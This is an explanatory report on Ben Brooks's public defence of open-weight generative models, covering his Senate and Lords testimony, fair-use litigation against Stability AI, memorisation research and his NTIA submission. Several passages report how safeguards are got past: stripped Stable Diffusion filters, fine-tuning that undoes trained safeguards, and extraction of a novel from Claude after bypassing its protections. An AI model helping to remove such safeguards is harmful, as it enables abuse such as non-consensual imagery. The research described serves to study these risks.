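# Ben Brooks and the Public Defence of Open Generative AI Models

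## Who is Ben Brooks, and what was he defending?

Ben Brooks is head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, which develops image-generating AI models, and an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard. His record as an advocate for open AI models begins at Stability AI, the British company behind the later versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Speaking for the company in 2023 and 2024, he testified to the US Senate and the UK Parliament and engaged with the European Union over its AI Act.

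Stability AI was one of the few prominent companies to publish its main generative models for anyone to download. OpenAI and Midjourney, two of its rivals in image generation, sold access to models that stayed on their own servers. Brooks had to defend both how Stability AI trained its models and its decision to release them. Artists and a photo agency were suing over the use of their pictures in training, and some legislators objected to the release because the company could not supervise what people did with the models afterwards.

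### Career

Brooks earned degrees in law, history and English at the University of Sydney. Before working in AI, he worked for three companies that depended heavily on regulators' consent. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, he set up the regulatory advocacy function at the ride-hailing company Uber. He helped develop the long-term vision for digital assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and dealt with rules for automated vehicles and airspace at Wing, Google's drone delivery service. His published biographies don't date these jobs and list them in varying order.

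Neither Stability AI nor Black Forest Labs has published exact dates for Brooks's moves. He was working at Stability AI by 12 July 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Some weeks later, the company introduced him as global head of public policy in *Expanding Our Leadership Team*, without saying when he had started. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) still listed him as Stability AI's head of public policy when it announced its new fellows in July 2024. The fellowship began on 1 September, so he probably left the company around then, a few months after its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned. AI Frontiers' *Ben Brooks*, the author page for an essay he published on 31 August 2025, describes him as a Berkman Klein fellow. By the time of a16z's *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, a 2026 interview from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he had "recently" joined Black Forest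 Labs full time.

In his last move, he rejoined people he already knew. Robin Rombach, who runs Black Forest Labs, helped invent the method behind Stable Diffusion as a researcher at LMU Munich. According to Germany Trade & Invest, Rombach then took part of his team to Stability AI and founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg in 2024. The company had 90 staff in June 2026.

### The export-control letter

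Brooks says he first contacted the Stable Diffusion team when a congresswoman was asking the White House for export controls to stop the technology's release. He did not name her, but the description fits Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. She wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in September 2022, a month after the model came out.

Eshoo asked both offices to use any powers they had, including export controls, against Stable Diffusion and similar releases, and to tell her what further powers they might need. She objected, in the full text that Vote Smart preserves, that anyone could use the model without hard restrictions, unlike OpenAI's DALL-E 2. She cited generated photographs of violently beaten Asian women that people had already posted, and 4chan threads that were filling with pornography, some of it showing real people.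 She added that users could bypass the model's filter for offensive images with the public code, and that Mostaque had told anyone who wanted to make offensive or sexual images to do so on their own graphics processors.

Her account of the mechanics was sound. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported the same month that people had quickly built and released versions without the filter. She had less evidence about the scale. She thought users had probably made sexual images of minors, but conceded that nobody could know how much illegal material existed, because the model ran on private computers.

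Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technical data to other countries. Anyone in any country can download a file from the public internet, so an export control on such a file is close to a ban on publishing it. The letter therefore threatened open release in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) criticized the letter on these grounds within three weeks. No export control on Stable Diffusion followed. When the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on AI models on 12 June 2026, it applied them to two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress then asked the department to explain its legal authority and criteria, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*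 (2026).

### Open weights, closed models and open source

A generative model is largely a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to any input. By early 2024, the Stable Diffusion models had between about 800 million and 8 billion parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, whereas customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and receive only the results.

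Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own hardware without sending any prompts or pictures to the developer. They can test it at length, build it into a product, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own data, and they can post the altered version for others. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to a US government agency for which Brooks was the contact, counted 2,036 variants of the company's SDXL image model. Some 1,400 outside developers had published them by February 2024. A bank or hospital may value running a model itself because its confidential data stays on its own systems. This privacy also helps a person who wants to make sexual images of a classmate, since no company sees the request.

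It also explains why a developer cannot recall a release. The owner of a closed model can patch it, suspend an abusive customer or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, but the copies on other people's machines keep working, and anyone can upload them again. Brooks acknowledged to a16z that a flawed model can be very difficult to withdraw once it is on sites such as Hugging Face or GitHub. He also accepts that someone with enough data, computing power and expertise can begin to undo safeguards trained into the weights. A filter that runs separately from the model, like the one Eshoo described, is far easier to remove. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids a range of unlawful and misleading uses, but a developer that cannot see how people use its model will struggle to enforce such terms.

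Developers of closed models can also lose control of their weights through leaks or theft. In its submission, Stability AI cited a language model whose weights had spread beyond the researchers meant to have them. Open developers, by contrast, accept this loss of control in advance.

"Open-weight" and "open source" are often treated as synonyms, and Brooks himself has used both. In Stability AI's filings, "open" means only that the weights are public. The established definition of open-source software sets further conditions, including that the licence must not discriminate against any field of endeavour, which is hard to reconcile with a list of prohibited uses such as Stable Diffusion's. Someone who has only the weights also lacks information about the training data, so they cannot retrace how the developer produced them in the way a programmer can rebuild a program from its source code.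 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition.

The distinction affects one of Brooks's main arguments, that open models let outsiders "look under the hood". Researchers can use the weights to probe what a model does, but the weights don't include a list of the works it was trained on. Stability AI's *Comments* acknowledged that researchers also need the datasets to find errors or omissions in them. Stable Diffusion did better than most models in this respect because its training data came from a public collection.

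### How Stable Diffusion was made, and by whom

The collection was LAION-5B, which the European nonprofit LAION had compiled from the public web. It holds about five billion pairs, each a link to an image and its caption, but not the images themselves. Brooks wrote in his Senate testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, that Stable Diffusion was trained on a filtered subset of two billion of these pairs.

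Training then went roughly as follows. The developers downloaded the pictures from the links, and the copyright dispute arises because this step involves copying them. Software compressed each picture into a smaller set of numbers and added random noise to those numbers. The model received the noisy version with the caption and estimated the added noise. When the estimate was wrong, the training program adjusted the weights slightly, and it repeated this across the whole dataset. The weights came to capture patterns that connect words to visual features, such as how fur looks on a dog or how light falls on water (both are Brooks's examples). To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

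Three organisations released versions of Stable Diffusion:

| Version | Released by |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (August 2022) | CompVis, the research group at LMU Munich |
| 1.5 | Runway, an AI company |
| 2.0 onwards (from late 2022), including SDXL | Stability AI |

This attribution comes from a footnote in Stability AI's 2024 submission. It differs from Eshoo's letter, which describes Stability AI as the company that released the model in August 2022. Both descriptions are partly right. The company made its name by helping to pay for the training, as Sifted put it, and Mostaque promoted the release, but the academic group published the first version. This division of roles matters for Brooks's account of safeguards. He told the Senate that Stability AI removed unsafe images from the training data in versions it had developed exclusively, which means 2.0 onward. That did not change the earlier weights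 already in circulation, which were the ones Eshoo had complained about.

### Fair use and the pending lawsuits

Brooks's answer to the copyright complaint was that training is fair use. Fair use is a doctrine of US law, set out in section 107 of the Copyright Act, that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's permission. Courts decide case by case, and they must consider four factors:

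1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts also ask here whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works usually enjoy stronger protection than factual ones.
3. The amount and importance of the part used, in relation to the whole work.
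4. The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

No single factor settles a case. For an image generator, the second and third factors at first seem unfavourable, since the developer copies entire pictures and many of them are creative. The defence therefore relies on the first and fourth. Brooks addressed both when he called training "transformative" and said that it does not interfere with the use and enjoyment of the original works.

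When Brooks testified in July 2023, three suits against Stability AI were pending. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed that January in a federal court in California, the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz had sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. Getty Images, the photo agency, had sued in Delaware in February, alleging that Stability AI had copied more than 12 million of its photographs. Getty had also brought a claim in the High Court in London, where the American doctrine of fair use does not apply. Brooks was therefore asking Congress to endorse a reading of the law on which his employer's liability partly depended.

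### Stability AI's commercial interest

The company also had a business reason to favour openness. It gave the weights away and sold computing capacity, access to models hosted on its own servers, and help for firms that wanted a customised version. The free downloads attracted developers who might later pay. In Brooks's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, written in late 2023, the company claims over 100 million downloads and says its models underpin "up to 80 percent" of all AI-generated images. The 80 percent figure rests on one outside estimate, from the website Everypixel.

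Stability AI's wide reach did not yet cover its costs. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was spending roughly $8 million a month that October, when it took an investment of just under $50 million from the chipmaker Intel. Its revenue in August had been $1.2 million. The company could hardly afford to license two billion pictures or seek official approval before each release, and rules that required either would have favoured richer competitors. Eshoo had suspected a financial motive from the start, citing reports that the company had released Stable Diffusion to help it raise capital.

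Brooks's figures on the benefits of openness therefore came from an interested party, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he was open about the link between paid services and free models. The company was also not fully open. In March 2024 it had yet to publish the weights of its music generator, Stable Audio, although it said it intended to release open variants. Larger firms have since made a strategy of opening some models and keeping others closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open and held back those of its stronger Muse Wonder.

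Stability AI now has different backers. The company announced in August that it had raised $76 million from a group that includes Sony Music, Universal Music and Warner Music, all large copyright owners (Stability AI, 2026).

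## What did he tell the Senate about copyright, and have his claims held up?

On 12 July 2023, Brooks testified about AI and copyright before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property, chaired by Chris Coons. One of the four other witnesses was the illustrator Karla Ortiz, who was suing his employer. His description of how image models learn has mostly held up, although he stated it more absolutely than research at the time supported. No American court has yet decided whether training an image generator is fair use.

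### The argument

Brooks built his case in four steps:

1. A model learns patterns that recur across billions of images and does not store the images themselves. He compared it to a person visiting an art gallery to learn to draw.
2. Its outputs are therefore new works and not collages of old ones.
3. The model is a tool. The user writes the prompt, adjusts the settings and decides what to do with the result.
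4. Training takes only facts, ideas and structures, which copyright does not protect, so it is fair use.

The developer still copies pictures in order to train the model. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who largely supported Brooks, told the senators that assembling and preparing the training data involves copying, and that this is the copying that fair use has to excuse. The first two steps matter because they describe what the copying is for. If the model keeps nothing of an artist's expression and its outputs repeat none of it, the copying looks more like a search engine's, which American courts have allowed.

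Brooks also tied copyright to openness. He said that because Stable Diffusion was trained on data from a public dataset, artists could search a website by name or image address to see whether the dataset included their work, and ask for its removal. Few developers of closed models offered anything similar. But this benefit came from the open dataset, not the open weights, and Brooks conceded in later written answers that developers may choose to keep their datasets closed. LAION withdrew the dataset that December, after researchers found suspected child abuse images in it.

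### Payment and consent

Coons asked twice whether Stability AI paid the owners of the works it used. Brooks replied by describing the scale and diversity of the data. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii then suggested to him that the company did not pay, and Brooks said that for the initial training "there is no arrangement in place".

Ortiz said that developers had used almost all of her work without asking, crediting or paying her. She said users had also typed artists' names into prompts to get pictures in their styles, and had used one Polish painter's name more than 400,000 times. (The transcript garbles the name, but she evidently meant Greg Rutkowski.) She wanted developers to start again from public-domain works and license any other work they used. She argued that an opt-out fails artists who don't know that their work is in a dataset, and comes too late once a model has been trained on it.

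Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music, which invested in Stability AI in 2026, answered the objection that billions of works are too many to license. He said streaming services already take in millions of licensed songs every week, even though music is harder to license than most media because each track carries separate rights in the recording and the composition. He added that consent is not only about money, since some artists refuse certain uses at any price, and cited the Beatles, who stayed off streaming services for years. However, music has large rights holders and established databases, which most pictures on the web lack.

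Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, could point to Firefly, an image generator that Adobe had trained on its own licensed stock photographs, openly licensed material and works out of copyright. Adobe had needed extra engineering to reach the quality it wanted from a smaller dataset. Firefly showed that a company with a large stock library could build a commercial image model without scraping the web, though not that a start-up could. Its training data was also less clean than it sounded. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney.

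Sag thought that training is usually fair use, but that the defence depends on what the model produces and that a developer who neglects good practice may lose it. Brooks did not stress this condition. Sag also told Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that competition from AI outputs should not decide whether training is fair use, so long as the outputs do not take an artist's original expression. Judges have since disagreed on whether such competition should be decisive.

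### The opt-out programme

Brooks's main concession to artists was letting them opt out of having their images used for training. He said Stability AI had received requests covering more than 160 million images and would leave those images out of upcoming training. Some press reports mistook the number of images for the number of people who had opted out. Brooks made that mistake easier by referring to "160 million opt-out requests" in his written testimony.

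The number is large, but it amounts to about 3% of the five billion pairs in LAION-5B. Stability AI trained on two billion of those pairs, so the requests covered at most 8% of the training set, and less if some of the images were not in it. The lack of requests for the remaining images doesn't show consent because, as Harleston remarked, it is hard to opt out if you don't know what has been opted in.

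Brooks said the dataset had also complied with robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers where not to go. That protects artists who run their own sites and know about the file, but not pictures that someone else has reposted.

Alex Padilla of California asked how a trained model could unlearn a work after an artist objected. Brooks said Stability AI could drop the images when it retrained a model from scratch, but other releases were fine-tuned versions of an existing model and might keep "the same kind of basic knowledge" from the original training.

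Open release made the problem harder, because a developer cannot recall published weights. An artist who opted out in 2023 gained some protection from future Stability AI models, but the company could not apply her opt-out to the models she was complaining about, because people had already downloaded copies and variants of them.

Whether artists are entitled to more than an opt-out depends on fair use. In a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office said an opt-out system was inconsistent with the principle that uses within an owner's statutory rights require consent. Fair use falls outside those rights, so the opt-out was voluntary if Brooks was right about training, and otherwise did not replace the need for permission.

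### Likeness laws and unanswered questions

Brooks was more willing to accept new laws on what people do with AI outputs. He told Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Coons that there should be clear rules against misusing a person's likeness, and that legislation might be justified for voices. But he thought "free experimentation with style" should stay legal. Rao went further and proposed a federal right against impersonation that would also cover an artist's style. Brooks's version would have helped a singer whose voice someone had cloned, but not Rutkowski.

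Thom Tillis, the subcommittee's senior Republican, followed up with 22 written questions. Brooks's *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (2023) supports right-of-publicity laws and laws against deepfakes, including non-consensual intimate imagery, and suggests that Congress might strengthen them. He was less forthcoming about copyright. When Tillis asked who should be liable if an AI system infringes, Brooks said the company could not comment on matters in litigation. He also gave no figure when asked how many copies of each work a developer makes, writing that the model may "review" an image a number of times.

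He also avoided discussing *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court had decided that May. The Court held that when the foundation licensed Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine, the portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from, and that its new style did not make that use transformative. The ruling posed a problem for image generators, because their outputs can illustrate the same articles and book covers as the pictures in their training data. When Tillis asked what the ruling meant for the fair use claim, Brooks repeated the claim without mentioning the case. Tillis then asked him to suppose that training is not transformative and to defend it on the other factors. Brooks again cited the litigation. His company faced three lawsuits and had good reason to be careful, but Congress did not hear his fallback argument.

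### A resignation over fair use

Stability AI set out the same position in comments to the Copyright Office in October 2023. Ed Newton-Rex, who led its audio team, resigned in November because he disagreed with that position. In his public statement, he quoted the company's submission and argued from the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. He wrote that generative models can produce works that compete with the ones they learned from, and that he could not see how training on those works without permission was fair. He later founded Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies developers who license their data.

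His own work gave the objection some force. His team had trained Stable Audio, the company's music generator, on licensed recordings, with a share of revenue for the rights holders. In his statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum later that autumn, Brooks noted that *TIME* had listed Stable Audio among the best inventions of 2023, but he did not mention the licences.

The forum statement repeats Brooks's July argument with one important change. He had told the subcommittee that models do not store their training data, but in the statement he limited this claim to "a properly trained model."

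### Do models store their training data?

Arithmetic supports Brooks's general point. A model with 800 million parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 gigabytes. That is less than one byte for each of two billion training images, so no compression method could fit them all in the model, though it could still contain a few.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown as much in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, published in January 2023, six months before the hearing. They took the 350,000 most frequent images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, starting from different random noise each time. The pictures would normally vary, so when many came out nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model was reproducing a training image and compared them with the original. From 175 million pictures they recovered 94 training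 images by a strict numerical test, and 109 when they also judged by eye.

Carlini and his colleagues recovered about 0.03% of the images they targeted. They had chosen the images most likely to be stored, so the rate for a typical training image should be much lower, though their method may have missed some stored images. The study refutes the claim that these models store nothing but is consistent with the weaker claim that they store very little. Brooks knew of the underlying problem. His written testimony in July describes "overfitting", a training defect, and concedes that a determined user might prompt a model into producing a lookalike. He proposed removing duplicates from the data, the remedy Carlini's results suggest.

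Later work helps explain what "properly trained" might mean. Tony Bonnaire and colleagues found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) that a diffusion model learns to make good new images fairly early in training and begins to memorise only later. Memorisation starts later when there are more training images, so a developer with a huge dataset can stop training before it begins, although images that appear hundreds of times in the data might still be memorised.

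Removing a memorised image after training is harder, which is relevant to Padilla's question about unlearning. Some researchers had proposed finding and deleting the few weights responsible for a memorised image. Antoni Kowalczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Dori* (2025) that small changes to the numerical form of the prompt could bring the image back. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can make such changes.

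Brooks made the same claim about language models, where it has held up less well. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested had memorised little of most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. Closed models have the problem too. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting nearly all of the same novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards.

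In November 2025 two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether an AI model contained copies of the works it was trained on. On 4 November the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's images, as quoted in Sidley's *UK first copyright vs AI decision* (2025). The finding helps Brooks, but the judge relied on expert evidence that went unchallenged, according to Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). On 11 November a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models could reproduce them from simple prompts. OpenAI said it intended to appeal, according to Mills & Reeve. The cases involved different works and different evidence, so both courts may have been right about the models they considered.

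### Does the user direct the tool?

Officials and judges have been unreceptive to Brooks's third step, which would let users who give a model detailed instructions register copyright in the results. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. Users can still claim copyright in what they contribute themselves, for example by editing.

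The High Court reached a similar view on Getty's trade mark claim, which Getty brought alongside its other claims because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with its watermark. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge did not accept that users control the model's outputs through their prompts, and treated the watermarked images as Stability AI's own commercial communication. Getty won on this narrow point, and Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge refused Stability AI permission to appeal it.

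Neither decision settles who is liable when an output infringes copyright, the question Brooks declined to answer. Stability AI still holds his position. In October 2026 it asked a California court to dismiss a suit by EVOX Productions over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing among other things that users generate the outputs and that training was fair use. The notice of motion gives 11 January 2027 as the hearing date, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

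### Fair use in the courts

The Copyright Office's May 2025 report, which does not bind judges, came before any American ruling on generative AI training. The Office expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to. It agreed with Brooks that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but it rejected his comparison with human learning. It also thought that commercial developers exceed fair use when they use vast numbers of works to make content that competes with those works, especially if they obtained them illegally.

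Two federal judges in California ruled on cases about books the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup called training Claude on books "exceedingly transformative" and held it to be fair use. He did not extend this to the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company later settled the claims over those copies for $1.5 billion. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, so Alsup did not have to consider a model that does.

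In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had produced so little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood a market with competing works even if they don't copy the originals. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well, a comparison Chhabria called inapt.

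This disagreement matters more for Brooks's case than the two results. He told the Senate that training does not interfere with the use and enjoyment of the original works. That is true if interference means copying the works, but doubtful if it includes drawing customers away from them. Illustrators may be at greater risk than novelists, because a client who needs a picture for an article can often accept any competent one.

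The first appeal court to rule on AI training found against the developer. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that on 29 September the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. The decision rules out the claim that training is always fair use. It does not test the rest of Brooks's argument, because ROSS's product created nothing new. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes how it answered lawyers' questions with passages from existing court opinions. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to try their reasoning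 in such cases soon.

Rights holders are already disputing the California rulings. In a brief supporting the authors and publishers suing OpenAI in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that *Warhol* undermines the older decisions developers rely on, and that even a transformative purpose would not settle whether the use is fair.

### The cases against Stability AI

The British case has gone furthest, but the court did not rule on training. Stability AI's witnesses testified that nobody had downloaded training data onto computers in the UK, according to Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI*, and Getty dropped its training claim during the trial. It also dropped its claim that outputs copied its photographs. The judge later had her order worded to make clear that the court had never ruled on either claim, as the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* shows.

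Getty's remaining argument was that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model contained no copies. According to Tobitt (2025), she allowed an appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she thought could have far-reaching effects for AI models and software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, arguing that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. If Getty wins, distributing weights in Britain could be unlawful even if everything Brooks said about storage is true.

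American courts will decide the question of fair use. Stability AI faces two suits there, Getty's refiled case in California and *Andersen*, brought by illustrators. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the illustrators' main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that the model itself infringes. He cited a boast by Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, that Stability AI had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Mostaque was exaggerating, since a file that small could not hold them all, but he had publicly claimed what Brooks told the Senate was untrue. Orrick has not ruled on whether the claim is correct or whether the training was fair use. He has postponed the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*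 (2026).

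## What did he ask regulators to do about open-weight models?

Brooks asked regulators to let developers publish weights without official permission, and to aim new rules at harmful uses and high-stakes products instead. He made this case most fully in March 2024, in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. He conceded that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse, but thought the evidence was too weak to justify licensing them. NTIA recommended no restrictions that July, although it kept licensing as a future option.

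### Earlier positions

In 2023 Stability AI had been more willing to discuss controls on powerful models. That May, Emad Mostaque wrote to Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, two senators who were considering how to regulate AI. In the letter, Stability AI (2023) accepted that larger models may pose a greater risk of misuse. It suggested that cloud providers might report very large training runs to the authorities, and that developers of some highly capable models might have to follow security guidelines.

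Brooks addressed the question on 12 September 2023, when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models. He separated three risks: unreliable models in sensitive products, dangerous new capabilities in the largest models, and deliberate misuse (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He expected the developer of a model that might have dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a harmful biological compound, to face "very robust evaluation frameworks" before perhaps releasing it. He did not say whether a regulator could then forbid the release. If so, the evaluation would work much like the licensing he opposed six months later.

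Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, argued for caution. He accepted that closed models are opaque and can entrench rich companies, but told the peers that open release is irreversible and often a business strategy. He compared open release with experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which scientists confine to secure laboratories. People had already fine-tuned open image models to generate child sexual abuse material. Brooks agreed with much of this and added that when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds the product, it may be unclear who should deal with which risk.

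He asked the government to make open innovation and competition an explicit policy objective, to fund work beyond the largest models, and to settle the copyright rules. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs* reports that the committee later called for market competition in AI to become "an explicit policy objective". In a debate on the committee's report, a speaker repeated Brooks's remark that the world relies on one search company, two social media companies and three cloud providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. Hogarth and another witness, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, had also warned about market concentration.

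### The submission to NTIA

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to consult on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights the public can download. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for instance by helping non-experts build weapons. Stability AI's image models fell outside the definition because they had at most 8 billion parameters, but the company also had language models with about 70 billion. Brooks reported "significant anxiety" among open developers that the order would lead to controls before release.

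Much of the submission, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, expands his earlier statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, often in the same words, so it is reasonable to treat its argument as his.

He said openness makes it possible to inspect a model, fine-tune it and keep data private. He said it also helps developers with little money, who can build on an open model without paying for the initial training, and that many open models are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. He put the cost of initial training at nearly $5 million for a 70-billion-parameter language model and $100 million for GPT-4.

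To support the last point, he wrote that some small models had nearly half of GPT-4's performance at barely a thousandth of its size. The comparison was flattering because he used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, on which random guessing would get 25% on average. GPT-4 scored about 86%, so a model with half its score was only about 18 points better than guessing.

### The ecosystem data

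The company counted 78,493 variants of 18 popular model families on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, up to February 2024. Six of the families it listed were:

| Model family | Third-party variants | Downloads of those variants |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 44,395 | 237,576,000 |
| T5 (Google) | 13,547 | 7,459,000 |
| Llama (Meta) | 12,132 | 11,622,000 |
| Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI) | 4,955 | 4,544,000 |
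| SDXL (Stability AI) | 2,036 | 916,330 |
| StableLM (Stability AI) | 258 | 18,550 |

BERT accounted for more than half of the variants and about 90% of the downloads in the company's full table. Google released it in 2018, and developers use it mainly to analyse and classify text, as the company acknowledged in a note. A BERT variant might sort customer complaints, but it is not a chatbot or image generator. The licensing proposals Brooks opposed targeted far more capable models. BERT's popularity therefore shows that developers will build on published weights, but it does not show what they would lose if governments restricted large generative models.

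The Llama figure is better evidence. Meta released Llama in February 2023, and outsiders had published more than 12,000 variants within about a year. SDXL's total is much smaller, but the model had been out for only seven months. The count also excludes variants of earlier Stable Diffusion versions and variants that hobbyists shared only on other sites, such as Civitai.

The numbers are approximate, as the company warned. The ten families in its full table add up to 79,735 variants, which is more than its stated total for all 18. The total may exclude SDXL, which the company included for comparison with the text models. More importantly, the counts don't distinguish useful variants from harmful ones. A model adapted for architects and one adapted to undress people in photographs each add one to the total.

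### Two kinds of risk and four layers of defence

Brooks distinguished product safety from misuse. Product safety concerns unsuitable models in sensitive applications, such as a financial chatbot that misleads a customer. Open weights can help with this, because a deployer can adjust the model before launch and outsiders can test it. Misuse covers deliberate harms such as disinformation, hacking and deepfakes, and it was here that he conceded the "unique challenges". He proposed four layers of defence:

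1. **Model:** the developer filters unsafe material out of the training data, fine-tunes the model to behave better, discloses known risks and sets licence terms.
2. **Deployer:** the company offering the model to the public filters prompts and outputs, and adds invisible watermarks to images.
3. **User:** laws against fraud, hacking, intimate-image abuse and other harms deter misuse.
4. **Platform:** social media and search companies use watermarks and other signals to detect harmful content and limit its spread.

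Brooks wrote in his forum statement that no mitigation is "watertight". By March he was calling the combined layers "an effective defense", but he gave no measurements of how well they worked together.

All four layers can operate when a company runs the model for its customers. They offer much less protection against someone who runs a model at home to make sexual images of a classmate. That person is both deployer and user, so they can leave out the filters and watermarks, or download a variant with the developer's safeguards already removed. Platforms may never see the pictures if they circulate only in private messages. That leaves the law, which mostly applies after the harm is done. Brooks pointed out that distributing such images was not yet a federal crime. Congress made it one in May 2025 through the Take It Down Act.

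Filtering training data had also proved difficult. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION's checks had missed the material, though this does not prove that illegal images passed Stability AI's own filter. Three months later, Brooks presented data filtering as part of the first line of defence without discussing the finding.

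The discovery also supported his case for transparency. The researchers could examine the collection because LAION had published it, whereas outsiders can't run the same check on a closed developer's private data.

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, advised NTIA to consider marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. It judged this risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, though models have since become far better at finding them. Brooks had quoted an earlier brief by the institute on the "weakness of evidence" that open models aid malicious uses, and applied it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But in its advice to NTIA, the institute judged the marginal risk considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery, the misuse most relevant to his employer's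 main product.

### Direct and indirect restrictions

Brooks objected most strongly to rules that would require developers to get official permission before training or publishing a model. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences for models as capable as GPT-4. India had told companies to get explicit permission before offering certain models, then amended the requirement. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, wanted to require a licence for any model that scored at least 70% on MMLU, ban training with more than 10^25 operations, and fast-track criminal proceedings for violators. Brooks estimated that the MMLU rule would cover at least 250 open models. His estimate was a good argument against Gladstone's threshold, but not against every form of licensing.

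He also argued that licensing would conflict with American law. Export rules generally exempt unclassified technology that is already public, and the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require approval before publication. He quoted *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, in which an appeals court sided in 1999 with a cryptographer who wanted to publish encryption code. The precedent is weaker than he implied, because the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The opinion also concerned source code, which programmers can read, and nobody can read a model's weights in that way.

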